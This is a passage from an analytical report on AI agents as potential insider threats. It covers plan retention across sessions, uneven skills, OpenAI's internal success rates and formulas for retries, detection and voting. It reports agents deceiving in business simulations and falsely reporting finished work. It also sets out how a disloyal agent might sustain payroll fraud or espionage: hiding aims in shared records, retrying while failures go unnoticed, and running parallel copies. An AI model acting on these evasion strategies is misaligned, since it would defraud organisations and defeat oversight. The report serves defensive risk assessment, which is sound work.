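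Long business simulations, by contrast, offer some evidence that agents can keep to an aim. Andon Labs says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception to increase their balances. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored customers' complaints. TechFeed says this misconduct occurred in a separate contest between several agents, which began with the same instruction to make money. These agents pursued one aim consistently and dishonestly, but that aim was in their instructions. An agent with a secret aim would have no such reminder and would have to keep the aim in mind some other way.

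### What outside memory adds

Some harnesses now keep the plan outside the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, Alibaba, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a record of what the task requires, what exists so far and which facts later steps will need. It picks one subtask and writes down what would count as finishing it. An executor does that subtask without the history of earlier rounds in its context. An auditor, which can inspect the computer but not change anything, then checks what actually happened.

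The manager marks an item as complete only when the auditor has found evidence for it, whatever the executor claims. A false belief like the one about the vending machine's deliveries should therefore not carry over into the next round. Sinha and colleagues tried keeping only the most recent turns. The record improves on that remedy because it removes clutter without losing the facts.

Ma and colleagues compared their harness with an ordinary one, Anthropic's Claude Code, using the same model in both:

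| Test | Model | Ordinary harness | Audited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (work across several kinds of software) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop office work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, small subset | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

On WeaveBench, changing the harness removed 60% of the failures. The gain for Opus 4.7 is only about five tasks, so it is much less certain. On the full set of desktop tasks, Qwen 3.7-Plus went from three successes to nine out of 108, so something other than memory limits it there. The manager and the auditor also use extra computing power, which may explain some of the improvement.

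All three roles normally ran on the same model, as the shopkeeper and the chief executive did in Project Vend. The auditor probably did better than the chief executive because it only had to compare files and screens with a written list, not decide what was wise.

Checks of this kind make an agent more consistent without changing what it is trying to do. In a simple version, Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, which reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. They note that averaging is impractical for many real actions, such as payments, because an agent can't undo them and try again, but they expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect.

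An organization that installs a better harness to get more useful work from an agent may therefore also remove a weakness it was relying on for safety. The harness helps less with a secret plan. The payroll accountant could keep her plan in her head, but in Ma and colleagues' design the executor's history disappears after every round, so the agent would have to keep a hidden aim in the shared record or in a file, where people can look for it.

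### Testing whether an agent can hold a plan

Such a test needs as many sessions, as much unrelated work and as many occasions to act as the real scheme would involve, but it doesn't need to take as long. An agent loses facts when its context fills up or a new session begins, not while it sits idle, so a simulated clock can skip the idle time. For the payroll fraud, the test would need 156 pay runs with ordinary bookkeeping in between.

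The agent doesn't have to commit a fraud. A harmless job can make the same demands on memory. For example, the agent could pay one employee a relocation allowance in every pay run, never exceed a limit that it learned on the first day, leave the allowance out of the salary summary that colleagues see, and stop paying when the employee's contract ends. The assessor can then add interruptions:

| Interruption | Weakness tested | Sign that the plan held |
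|---|---|---|
| A new session every ten pay runs, with only the stored notes | Small context and poor summaries | The agent still pays the right amount and respects the limit |
| A wrong date planted in the notes | Early mistakes treated as facts | The agent checks the contract and corrects the notes |
| A question from an auditor about something the agent said 80 pay runs earlier | Lost facts | The agent gives the same explanation |
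| An urgent project that takes up most of the work for several months | Drift | The agent keeps up the allowance without a reminder |
| The contract ends and nobody mentions it | Forgotten final steps | The allowance stops at the next pay run |

The assessor should score the payroll records themselves, because an agent may report that it has finished when it hasn't. To check the agent's plan from time to time, the assessor should copy the whole run at that point and question the copy while the original continues, because questioning the original would remind it of the plan.

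Evaluators should run each scenario both in the harness the organization uses now and in the best one it could plausibly install within a year. If the agent fails only in the current harness, its forgetfulness is a poor safeguard because a software update could fix it.

Twenty varied scenarios are enough for a rough answer. At 95% confidence, the agent's true success rate is probably below 14% if it never keeps to the plan until the end, and probably above 86% if it does so in all 20. The assessor should also note where the agent fails, because a failure that always happens at the same point is easier to fix than failures at a different point each time. If the agent always forgets to stop the allowance, for example, it needs only one extra line in its notes.

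At least one run should also last several weeks in real time, because a simulated clock leaves out events such as an expired password or a change of model halfway through. For a human comparison, the organization can check its own payroll records for how often staff have kept paying an allowance after it should have stopped.

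## Finding the weak skills that hold an agent back in real work

An agent that sticks to its plan for a year can still fail because the job requires one skill it is bad at. A time horizon hides such weaknesses because it averages over tasks that need different skills. An assessor therefore has to work out which skills a job requires, how good the agent is at each, and whether it could do the same harm without the skills it lacks.

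### Where the idea comes from and how to measure it

Researchers at Harvard, the Boston Consulting Group and elsewhere introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" in a 2023 study of consultants who used AI at work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the observation that how hard a task seems to people doesn't predict whether AI can do it.

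A year later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence". He contrasted AI with people, whose abilities are closely correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* gives an everyday example. A software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

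The unevenness is older than the name. In 2020 GPT-3 could handle complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure jaggedness. The first step is to choose a list of skills, which could be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. Practical skills suit an insider assessment best, because an assessor can match them to the parts of a job. Such lists can become too long to use easily, though, and the European Commission's list of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries.

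The next step is to compare the model with people on each skill. If x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the standard deviation of human scores, then

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means that the model scores one standard deviation above the average person, or the average expert if the comparison group consists of experts. Morris and colleagues suggest capping z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. Its jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

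J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

Here N is the number of skills and z̄ is the average z-score. They illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of visual puzzles:

| | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

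The newer model is better at both skills and less jagged, because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics. Two tests are too few to describe a whole model, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as a worked example.

The index alone is a poor guide to insider risk, because an agent that is equally bad at everything and one that is equally superhuman at everything both score 0. The profile is more useful because it shows each skill separately. Gemini's visual reasoning went from roughly the bottom 16% of people to somewhat above average in one generation, so an organization that had relied on that weakness would have lost its protection. Morris and colleagues also compare bare models with people who have no tools, so an assessor would have to repeat the comparison with the agent in its harness and the employees using their own software.

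### Why training leaves gaps

The usual explanation for jaggedness is that developers can train a skill most easily when a computer can check the result. In a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program scores each attempt. The developers then adjust the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works well for math problems with known answers and for code that has to pass tests, but nobody has a program that can score whether an explanation would satisfy a suspicious supervisor. Morris and colleagues suggest that training toward specific goals may make a model more jagged, while more or different data in the first stage of training may make it smoother.

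Developers also choose which skills to pay for. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says developers spend billions of dollars paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers.

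Dwarkesh, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks this spending shows that the companies don't expect models to learn on the job soon the way people do. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. If models could soon learn the same way, there would be little reason to teach them each skill in advance. He accepts that teaching every copy to use a browser once is more efficient than having each copy learn separately. But if he is right about the rest, agents will be strongest at skills that many customers want and weakest at knowledge peculiar to one firm, and embezzlement requires both.

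Benchmarks and this kind of training favour the same skills, because both need results that a computer can check. Lee points out that tasks in a real workplace often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work was good. A high benchmark score is therefore most informative about work that resembles the training.

### When one weak skill decides the result

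Some jobs need every one of several skills. If success at each part is independent of the others, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a simplified version of the payroll fraud, an agent might have a 95% chance of adding the fake employee without a mistake, 95% of keeping the employee in the pay runs, 90% of producing documents that match, and 30% of answering the supervisor's questions convincingly. These average 78%, but the chance of getting all four right is only 24%. The weakest skill, answering the supervisor, limits the agent most. Perfecting the other three would raise the overall chance to 30%, while doubling this one to 60% would raise it to 49%.

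Multiplying the chances of success on each part only approximates the chance of finishing the task, because an agent that does one part well may be more likely to do the next part well. But however the parts are related, the agent's chance of finishing can't exceed its chance of succeeding at the part it does worst.

Coey's *On Jaggedness* applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It borrows economists' O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It argues that an AI system can do little on its own if it is much worse than people at any one task in a sequence.

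The arithmetic changes when one skill can stand in for another. An agent that needs a set of client figures might have a 70% chance of finding them in a shared folder, a 40% chance of reconstructing them from bank records, and a 10% chance of persuading a colleague to send them. If it can try only one of these and knows its own strengths, its chance is 70%. If it can try all three and the failures are independent, its chance is

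1 − (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 84%

Without any power of persuasion it would still be 82%, so being bad at persuasion hardly matters.

Most jobs combine both patterns. If the agent can get the figures by any route but must then explain them to the supervisor, which it still has a 30% chance of doing successfully, its overall chance drops to 25%. The assessor can find the skill that most limits the agent by having a person take over one part at a time. In the payroll example, having a person answer the supervisor's questions perfectly raises the success rate from 24% to 81%, while having a person prepare the documents perfectly raises it only to 27%.

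Coey expects companies to redesign jobs around new sequences of tasks that AI does well. A disloyal agent could likewise choose a scheme made up of tasks it does well. The payroll fraud suited an accountant everybody trusted, and an agent with the same permissions would have no reason to copy it. If weakness at one skill keeps an agent from carrying out a scheme, that weakness protects the organization only from schemes that need the same skill.

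### OpenAI's figures for real work

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the research tasks that its staff give to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and measured how often agents finished them without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

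The rates differed at least as much between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates for monitoring and inference code from 1 August to 18 October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives rates for technical questions and training environments. Some of these categories are broader than others and may overlap.

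| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Ease of checking, the usual explanation for uneven skills, doesn't fit this pattern very well. Engineers can test code automatically, yet agents did worst at a kind of coding and much better at communication, which is harder to score. Monitoring tasks may be shorter. Code that serves a model to millions of users also has to work with a large private system, and its faults may show up only under heavy load. Ease of checking is probably one cause among several, so an assessor shouldn't assume that an agent is good at a task just because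 a computer could check the result.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' judgment. TechRadar reports that agents have weaknesses in planning experiments and software quality, and that they produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some researchers said agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop".

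They still value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae describes another internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model.

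That poll is OpenAI's closest comparison of an agent with a competent employee, and the result counts against the sceptics. But the researchers were choosing an assistant whose mistakes they would correct, so they might reasonably prefer one that is fast and often wrong to one that is slow and usually right. An insider can't rely on that help, because it has to hide its work from the people who could correct it.

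In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) cautions that running time measures activity and is little guide to the quality of the output.

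### What the success rates leave out

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise between March and October doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose, for example, that an agent completes 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improves. If 26% of the tasks it receives are routine, its success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what it is good at and the routine share rises to 72%, its success rate rises to 46%, which would reproduce OpenAI's whole improvement.

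A shift that large seems unlikely, and there is some evidence of a shift the other way. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents improved more than the success rates suggest. OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same tasks to separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks.

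According to the September report, OpenAI at that time used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. It has since updated the method. Counting this way leaves out work whose success is a matter of opinion. Figures from real work are less artificial than a benchmark, but like a benchmark they somewhat favor tasks whose results can be checked.

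OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention. An AI insider could get some help by disguising its questions as ordinary work, but it couldn't ask a colleague to fix a fraud that had gone wrong, so success rates without human help are the right ones for assessing AI insiders.

METR's November update tests judgment more directly, with open-ended tasks such as designing an evaluation and scoring philosophical arguments. The models failed to design a useful evaluation, which supports the complaints from OpenAI's researchers, since the task requires deciding what is worth measuring. The failure is less informative about how the models compare with a competent human insider, such as an accountant, because few accountants could design a useful AI evaluation either.

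### Naam's sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam draws a much bleaker conclusion from OpenAI's data than OpenAI does. He estimates that the longest tasks OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time take about 16 minutes. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, his estimate is about nine minutes.

Naam compares these figures with estimates based on benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models that METR has tested, a gain of about five points has come with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so one can use the ECI score of an untested model to estimate its horizon. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times as long as the real-work figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies benchmark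 estimates of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

Part of this gap comes from the conversion. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. Newer agents are probably better than Mythos Preview, but the rest depends on extending a rule of thumb.

Naam himself raises the most important reply: experts in a field may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers take. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, a tenfold correction reduces the gaps to about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Using the factor of 5 to 18 that METR found on its own code would leave a twofold to sevenfold gap at OpenAI. The correction would be smaller if OpenAI's estimates assume someone less familiar with the work.

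Another reply is that researchers' requests are often ambiguous, and a few are impossible, whereas a benchmark task has a clear goal and at least one known solution. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faults in agents' tools, and he says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. A human would also fail at some of these requests, though a good employee would ask what the researcher meant.

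Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate may bias the level of agents' success rates as well as their growth. Researchers keep some tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail, which makes the success rates higher than they would be across all the work. But a failed attempt does little harm, so researchers may also give agents unpromising tasks that they would never give a colleague, which would lower the rates. Nobody has published enough about the tasks researchers keep to show which effect is larger.

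### Putting both readings on one curve

OpenAI reports that agents' success has doubled, while Naam argues that the tasks agents can do reliably are still very short and are getting longer only slowly. A simple calculation shows that both claims can be true of the same data.

METR's curve is a straight line when the log-odds of success are plotted against doublings of task length. We can draw such a line through OpenAI's two groups of tasks if we treat them as three-hour and six-hour tasks. In October, success rates of 46% and 35% give log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.46. The line reaches 50% success at 0.35 doublings below three hours, or about 2.4 hours, and 80% at 3.4 doublings below, or about 17 minutes.

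| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The 80% horizon lagged because success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the line relating success to task length.

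The 80% figures are fragile because they lie far outside the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. If it had been 38%, the 80% horizon would be seven minutes, so better performance on long tasks would look like worse reliability. The 50% horizon stays between 2.1 and 2.5 hours in both cases. The March and October lines also cross at about eight minutes, so October's agents would appear worse than March's on tasks shorter than that. This is hard to believe unless researchers had started giving them harder short tasks.

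The way to check such a straight line is against results on short tasks. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for the 80% horizon is close to the line's 17, but he adjusted OpenAI's results upward to get it. Without that adjustment, the horizon must be shorter. The line therefore somewhat overestimates performance on short tasks, and the recent growth in the 80% horizon is uncertain.

Jaggedness could keep the 80% horizon low even as agents improve. If 15% of the tasks at every length need a skill that the agent lacks, it has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall, but only 59% of them to succeed 50% of the time. If more than 20% of tasks need the missing skill, the agent has no 80% horizon at all, however good it is at everything else. In mixed work, the 80% horizon may therefore depend more on how many kinds of task an agent can do than on how long it can work reliably.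 An insider that picks its own task can avoid the kinds it does badly, so Naam's figure probably understates how long a harmful task it could complete.

We can also compare benchmark and real-work results on a single long job, such as a payroll fraud that would take the accountant 40 hours. OpenAI's October line, extended to 40 hours, gives an agent a 13% chance of finishing. On METR's scale, the same job would count as 200 to 720 hours, the time a newcomer would need, if the factor of 5 to 18 applies. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra, would then have an 8% to 20% chance of finishing, based on METR's shared slope.

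This agreement is partly luck. OpenAI's line extends to five times the upper limit of its longest group, research differs from bookkeeping, and the factor for newcomers comes from a few problems in one codebase. Even so, much of Naam's gap seems to come from measuring human time in different ways. An assessor who has described the insider's job in an experienced employee's hours should start from about 13%, rather than the 21% to 33% that METR's curves gave before this correction.

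### Are the weak spots filling in?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a structural property of current model designs and of the way developers scale them. If they are right, better models will keep having odd weaknesses, though any particular weakness may disappear, as the visual reasoning example shows.

OpenAI's rates by kind of work cover only one period, so they can't show whether the lowest are catching up. Other evidence from inside the company suggests that some are. Its September report describes agents as very good at troubleshooting internal research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead.

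This evidence is anecdotal, but it weakens the case for relying on agents' ignorance of a particular firm. Knowing how an organization's systems work is one of a human insider's main advantages, and Dwarkesh expected models to have trouble acquiring this kind of knowledge. OpenAI's agents may have had unusually good access to documents and code, so agents could do worse at a firm that writes little down.

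Agents are also starting to contribute ideas. According to Infobae, researchers who work on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Another interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

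There is also reason to expect the unevenness to persist. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up to 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but this was on clearly defined tasks. The Rundown AI notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. If they don't, faster progress will widen the gap between agents' strong and weak skills, and agents will get better at jobs that need both only as fast as their weak skills improve. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck.

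Some skill will always be an agent's weakest, so for each harmful job, the assessor should track how good the agent is at the skill that most limits its success. The organization would learn more from testing that one skill every quarter than from another general benchmark score.

### Does insider harm need the weak skills?

Agents' best-documented weaknesses are in planning experiments, writing code for very large systems, and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Most of the insiders convicted of fraud in the 2012 cases needed none of these skills. The table pairs four insider acts with the nearest evidence about agents. The skill that most limits agents on each act is an estimate, because nobody has tested agents on any of these acts from start to finish.

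| Insider act | Skills it needs | Nearest evidence about agents | Probable binding skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a credit report | Finding and editing a record | Good results on short, clear tasks | None, if the agent has permission |
| Deleting files with a logic bomb | Writing code; knowing the firm's systems | 25% to 43% on OpenAI's software work, much of it harder | Knowledge of the systems |
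| Payroll fraud over several years | Bookkeeping; a consistent story; noticing suspicion | 69% on communication at OpenAI | Judging what colleagues suspect |
| Espionage over several years | Choosing what to take; staying hidden | Poor results when METR's staff judged open-ended work | Judgment |

Weak judgment protects an organization best against the last two. Even there, an agent may be able to substitute a strong skill for the weak one. A human spy who can take only a few documents has to know which ones matter. An agent with access to a whole archive could take everything and leave the choice to whoever receives it, so limiting how much data the agent can move would protect the organization more than the agent's poor judgment does.

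An agent's weak skills can also make deliberate harm harder to recognize. Coey worries that AI's skills may be uneven in an alien way that institutions aren't built to handle. When an experienced accountant pays the same supplier twice and misfiles the invoice, an auditor has reason to suspect dishonesty, because someone that competent rarely makes both mistakes. The same mistakes are little evidence of dishonesty in an agent, which may write excellent tax memos and still make both by accident. OpenAI's researchers already expect to find errors in work that looks finished, and colleagues who correct such errors every day may correct a deliberate one without reporting it.

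## Allowing for retries, checks and many copies

The 13% estimate for the 40-hour payroll fraud is the chance that one agent finishes it in one attempt, with nothing checking its work. The chance is higher if the agent can quietly start again after a failure, and lower if the job requires the same success many times and any failure exposes the agent. A harness can also make several copies of an agent compare answers before any of them acts, which removes many of the errors that spoil long jobs.

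### One success in many tries, or success every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time and makes five independent tries. Its chance of at least one success is 99%, but its chance of succeeding all five times is only 8%. If p is the chance of success on one try and k the number of tries, then

any of k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all of k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from programming, where an automatic test can pick out an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a customer service benchmark, proposed pass^k because customers who ask for the same thing should get the same result.

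Stealing a document, obtaining a password and planting a logic bomb each need only one success, while the payroll fraud has to succeed every time. Espionage has both requirements, since a spy needs only one way into an archive but has to give a believable answer every time a colleague asks what they were doing there.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. The study ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or deciding whether an employee may use an internal application, and checked the company's records afterwards. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of single tries, at least once on 89% of tasks, and all 20 times on 11%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 67% of single tries and all 20 times on 48% of tasks.

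Qwen failed all 20 tries on about one task in nine, while Opus 5 succeeded every time on nearly half of the tasks. If every try were independent and every task equally hard, Qwen would have succeeded at least once on practically all the tasks, and each model would have succeeded 20 times out of 20 on fewer than one task in a thousand.

### Trying again until someone notices

Let d be the chance that a failed try leads someone to end the agent's access. A try can then have three results. The agent succeeds, with probability p; it fails and loses its access, with probability (1 − p)d; or it fails and can try again, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). If it can try again, it is back where it started, with the same chance of eventual success as before. Calling that chance P,

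P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success on one try | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 13% | 94% | 60% | 23% | 13% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |

An agent that succeeds on 30% of tries will eventually succeed 81% of the time if one failure in ten ends its access, 46% of the time if half of them do, and 30% of the time if all of them do. In the first case, it needs only three tries for a 61% chance of success. Unreliability therefore limits an agent only where its failures are visible or have consequences for it. Even an agent that fails 19 times in 20 is a serious threat if almost nobody reacts to the failures.

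Under the formula, the odds of eventual success are the odds of success on a single try divided by d, so raising d from 10% to 50% cuts them to a fifth, however skilled the agent is. On the October line through OpenAI's results, each doubling of an agent's horizon raises its log-odds of success on a given job by 0.46, so the agent would need about 3.5 doublings to return to its original odds. At four months per doubling, that would take roughly 14 months.

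A failed attempt ends an agent's access only if someone notices it and acts on it. If staff notice 60% of failed attempts but suspend the agent after only a quarter of those, d is 15%, and an agent that succeeds on 30% of tries has a 74% chance of eventually succeeding. d may well be lower for agents than for people. An employee who tried to open a colleague's pay records would probably have to explain why, but when an agent does the same, someone will probably report a bug and restart it with the same permissions. An assessor can measure d by having a test agent make 20 harmless failed attempts and counting how many lead someone to suspend its account.

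Failures can also be hard to detect. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so neither its final message nor its commands showed that anything was wrong. That lowers d, but it also means the agent may not know it has failed and so can't decide to try again.

Running many copies at once weakens the protection further, because the formula applies only if staff can respond between tries. Suppose five copies try simultaneously and independently, each with a 30% chance of success. At least one succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 46% for a single agent making one try at a time with d at 50%. At the same d, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the five copies fails and triggers a response, but the response may come after another copy has already taken the file.

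### When the tries fail together

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p stays the same. But p may rise as an agent learns from its failures, or fall as it uses up its best ideas and colleagues grow wary. It can also vary between jobs. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance at half of its jobs and no chance at the other half, for an average of 30%. With d at 10%, it eventually succeeds at 47% of them instead of the 81% in the table. Such variation lowers the result whenever d is between 0 and 100%, because each further increase in p adds less to the chance of eventual success. Using an average success rate in the formula therefore gives an upper limit.

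Agents seem to fail some tasks almost every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had three tries at each task. It succeeded at least once on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, but on none of another group of 18. Different models can share these weaknesses. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), all six models tested failed the same 29 of 90 tasks.

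The same clustering helps agents when a job needs success every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four tries. Averaged over models, that length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If tries were independent, METR's logistic curve would make it about five times shorter for an agent with Mythos Preview's slope and 16 times shorter for one with Opus 4.6's. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger from agents that need only one success and understates the danger from agents that must succeed every time.

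*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a string of failures doesn't prove a job is impossible for an agent. An agent that has failed all 20 of its attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 14%, which would give it a 62% chance of eventual success if d is 10%.

### Reliability is more than average success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) argue that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They propose twelve measures, which cover whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with changed conditions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe harm when it does.

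Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2q − 1)² over tasks, where q is the share of tries on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four tries out of five.

The researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of GAIA's 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They left out the other 24 airline tasks, which contained errors. Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

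This supports the sceptics when a scheme needs many successes in a row. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone. But for a thief who needs only one success, inconsistency is a reason to try again. An agent that always fails and one that always succeeds both get a consistency score of 1, so the score can't be used to tell a harmless agent from a dangerous one.

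Measures of how well models know when they are right matter more directly for retries. Recent models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate better than earlier models' did, but on GAIA they haven't become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. An agent with that weakness may mistake a failure for a success and stop, or repeat a theft that has already worked.

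The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Its newest Anthropic model was Claude Opus 4.7, so its finding of slow progress doesn't cover Opus 5, which completed 48% of business tasks correctly in all 20 attempts.

### How checking stops errors from adding up

Majority voting is a simple way for a harness to catch errors. Three copies of an agent do the same step, and the harness accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy errs independently with probability e, and wrong copies agree with one another, the vote goes wrong with probability

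3e² − 2e³

A 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%. On a 1,000-step job in which every step has to be right, the chance of success rises from 0.004% to about 74%. Five copies would raise it to 99%. Errors still compound, as LeCun argues, but so few are left that the compounding hardly matters over 1,000 steps.

Checks between the stages of a job also improve the success rate more than repeating the whole job does. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* divides terminal tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and 47% of its runs passed six in a row. One independent retry of the whole job would raise that 47% to 72%. One retry of each failed segment would raise it to about 92%, if the agent could detect the failure and undo the damage.

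### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin tested step-by-step voting on a very long task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

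Earlier experiments had asked one model to write out the whole solution, and success rates collapsed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each copy received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other.

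If the right answer has probability p on each vote and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a 1% error rate per step, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all million steps, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer job needs only slightly more voting on each step.

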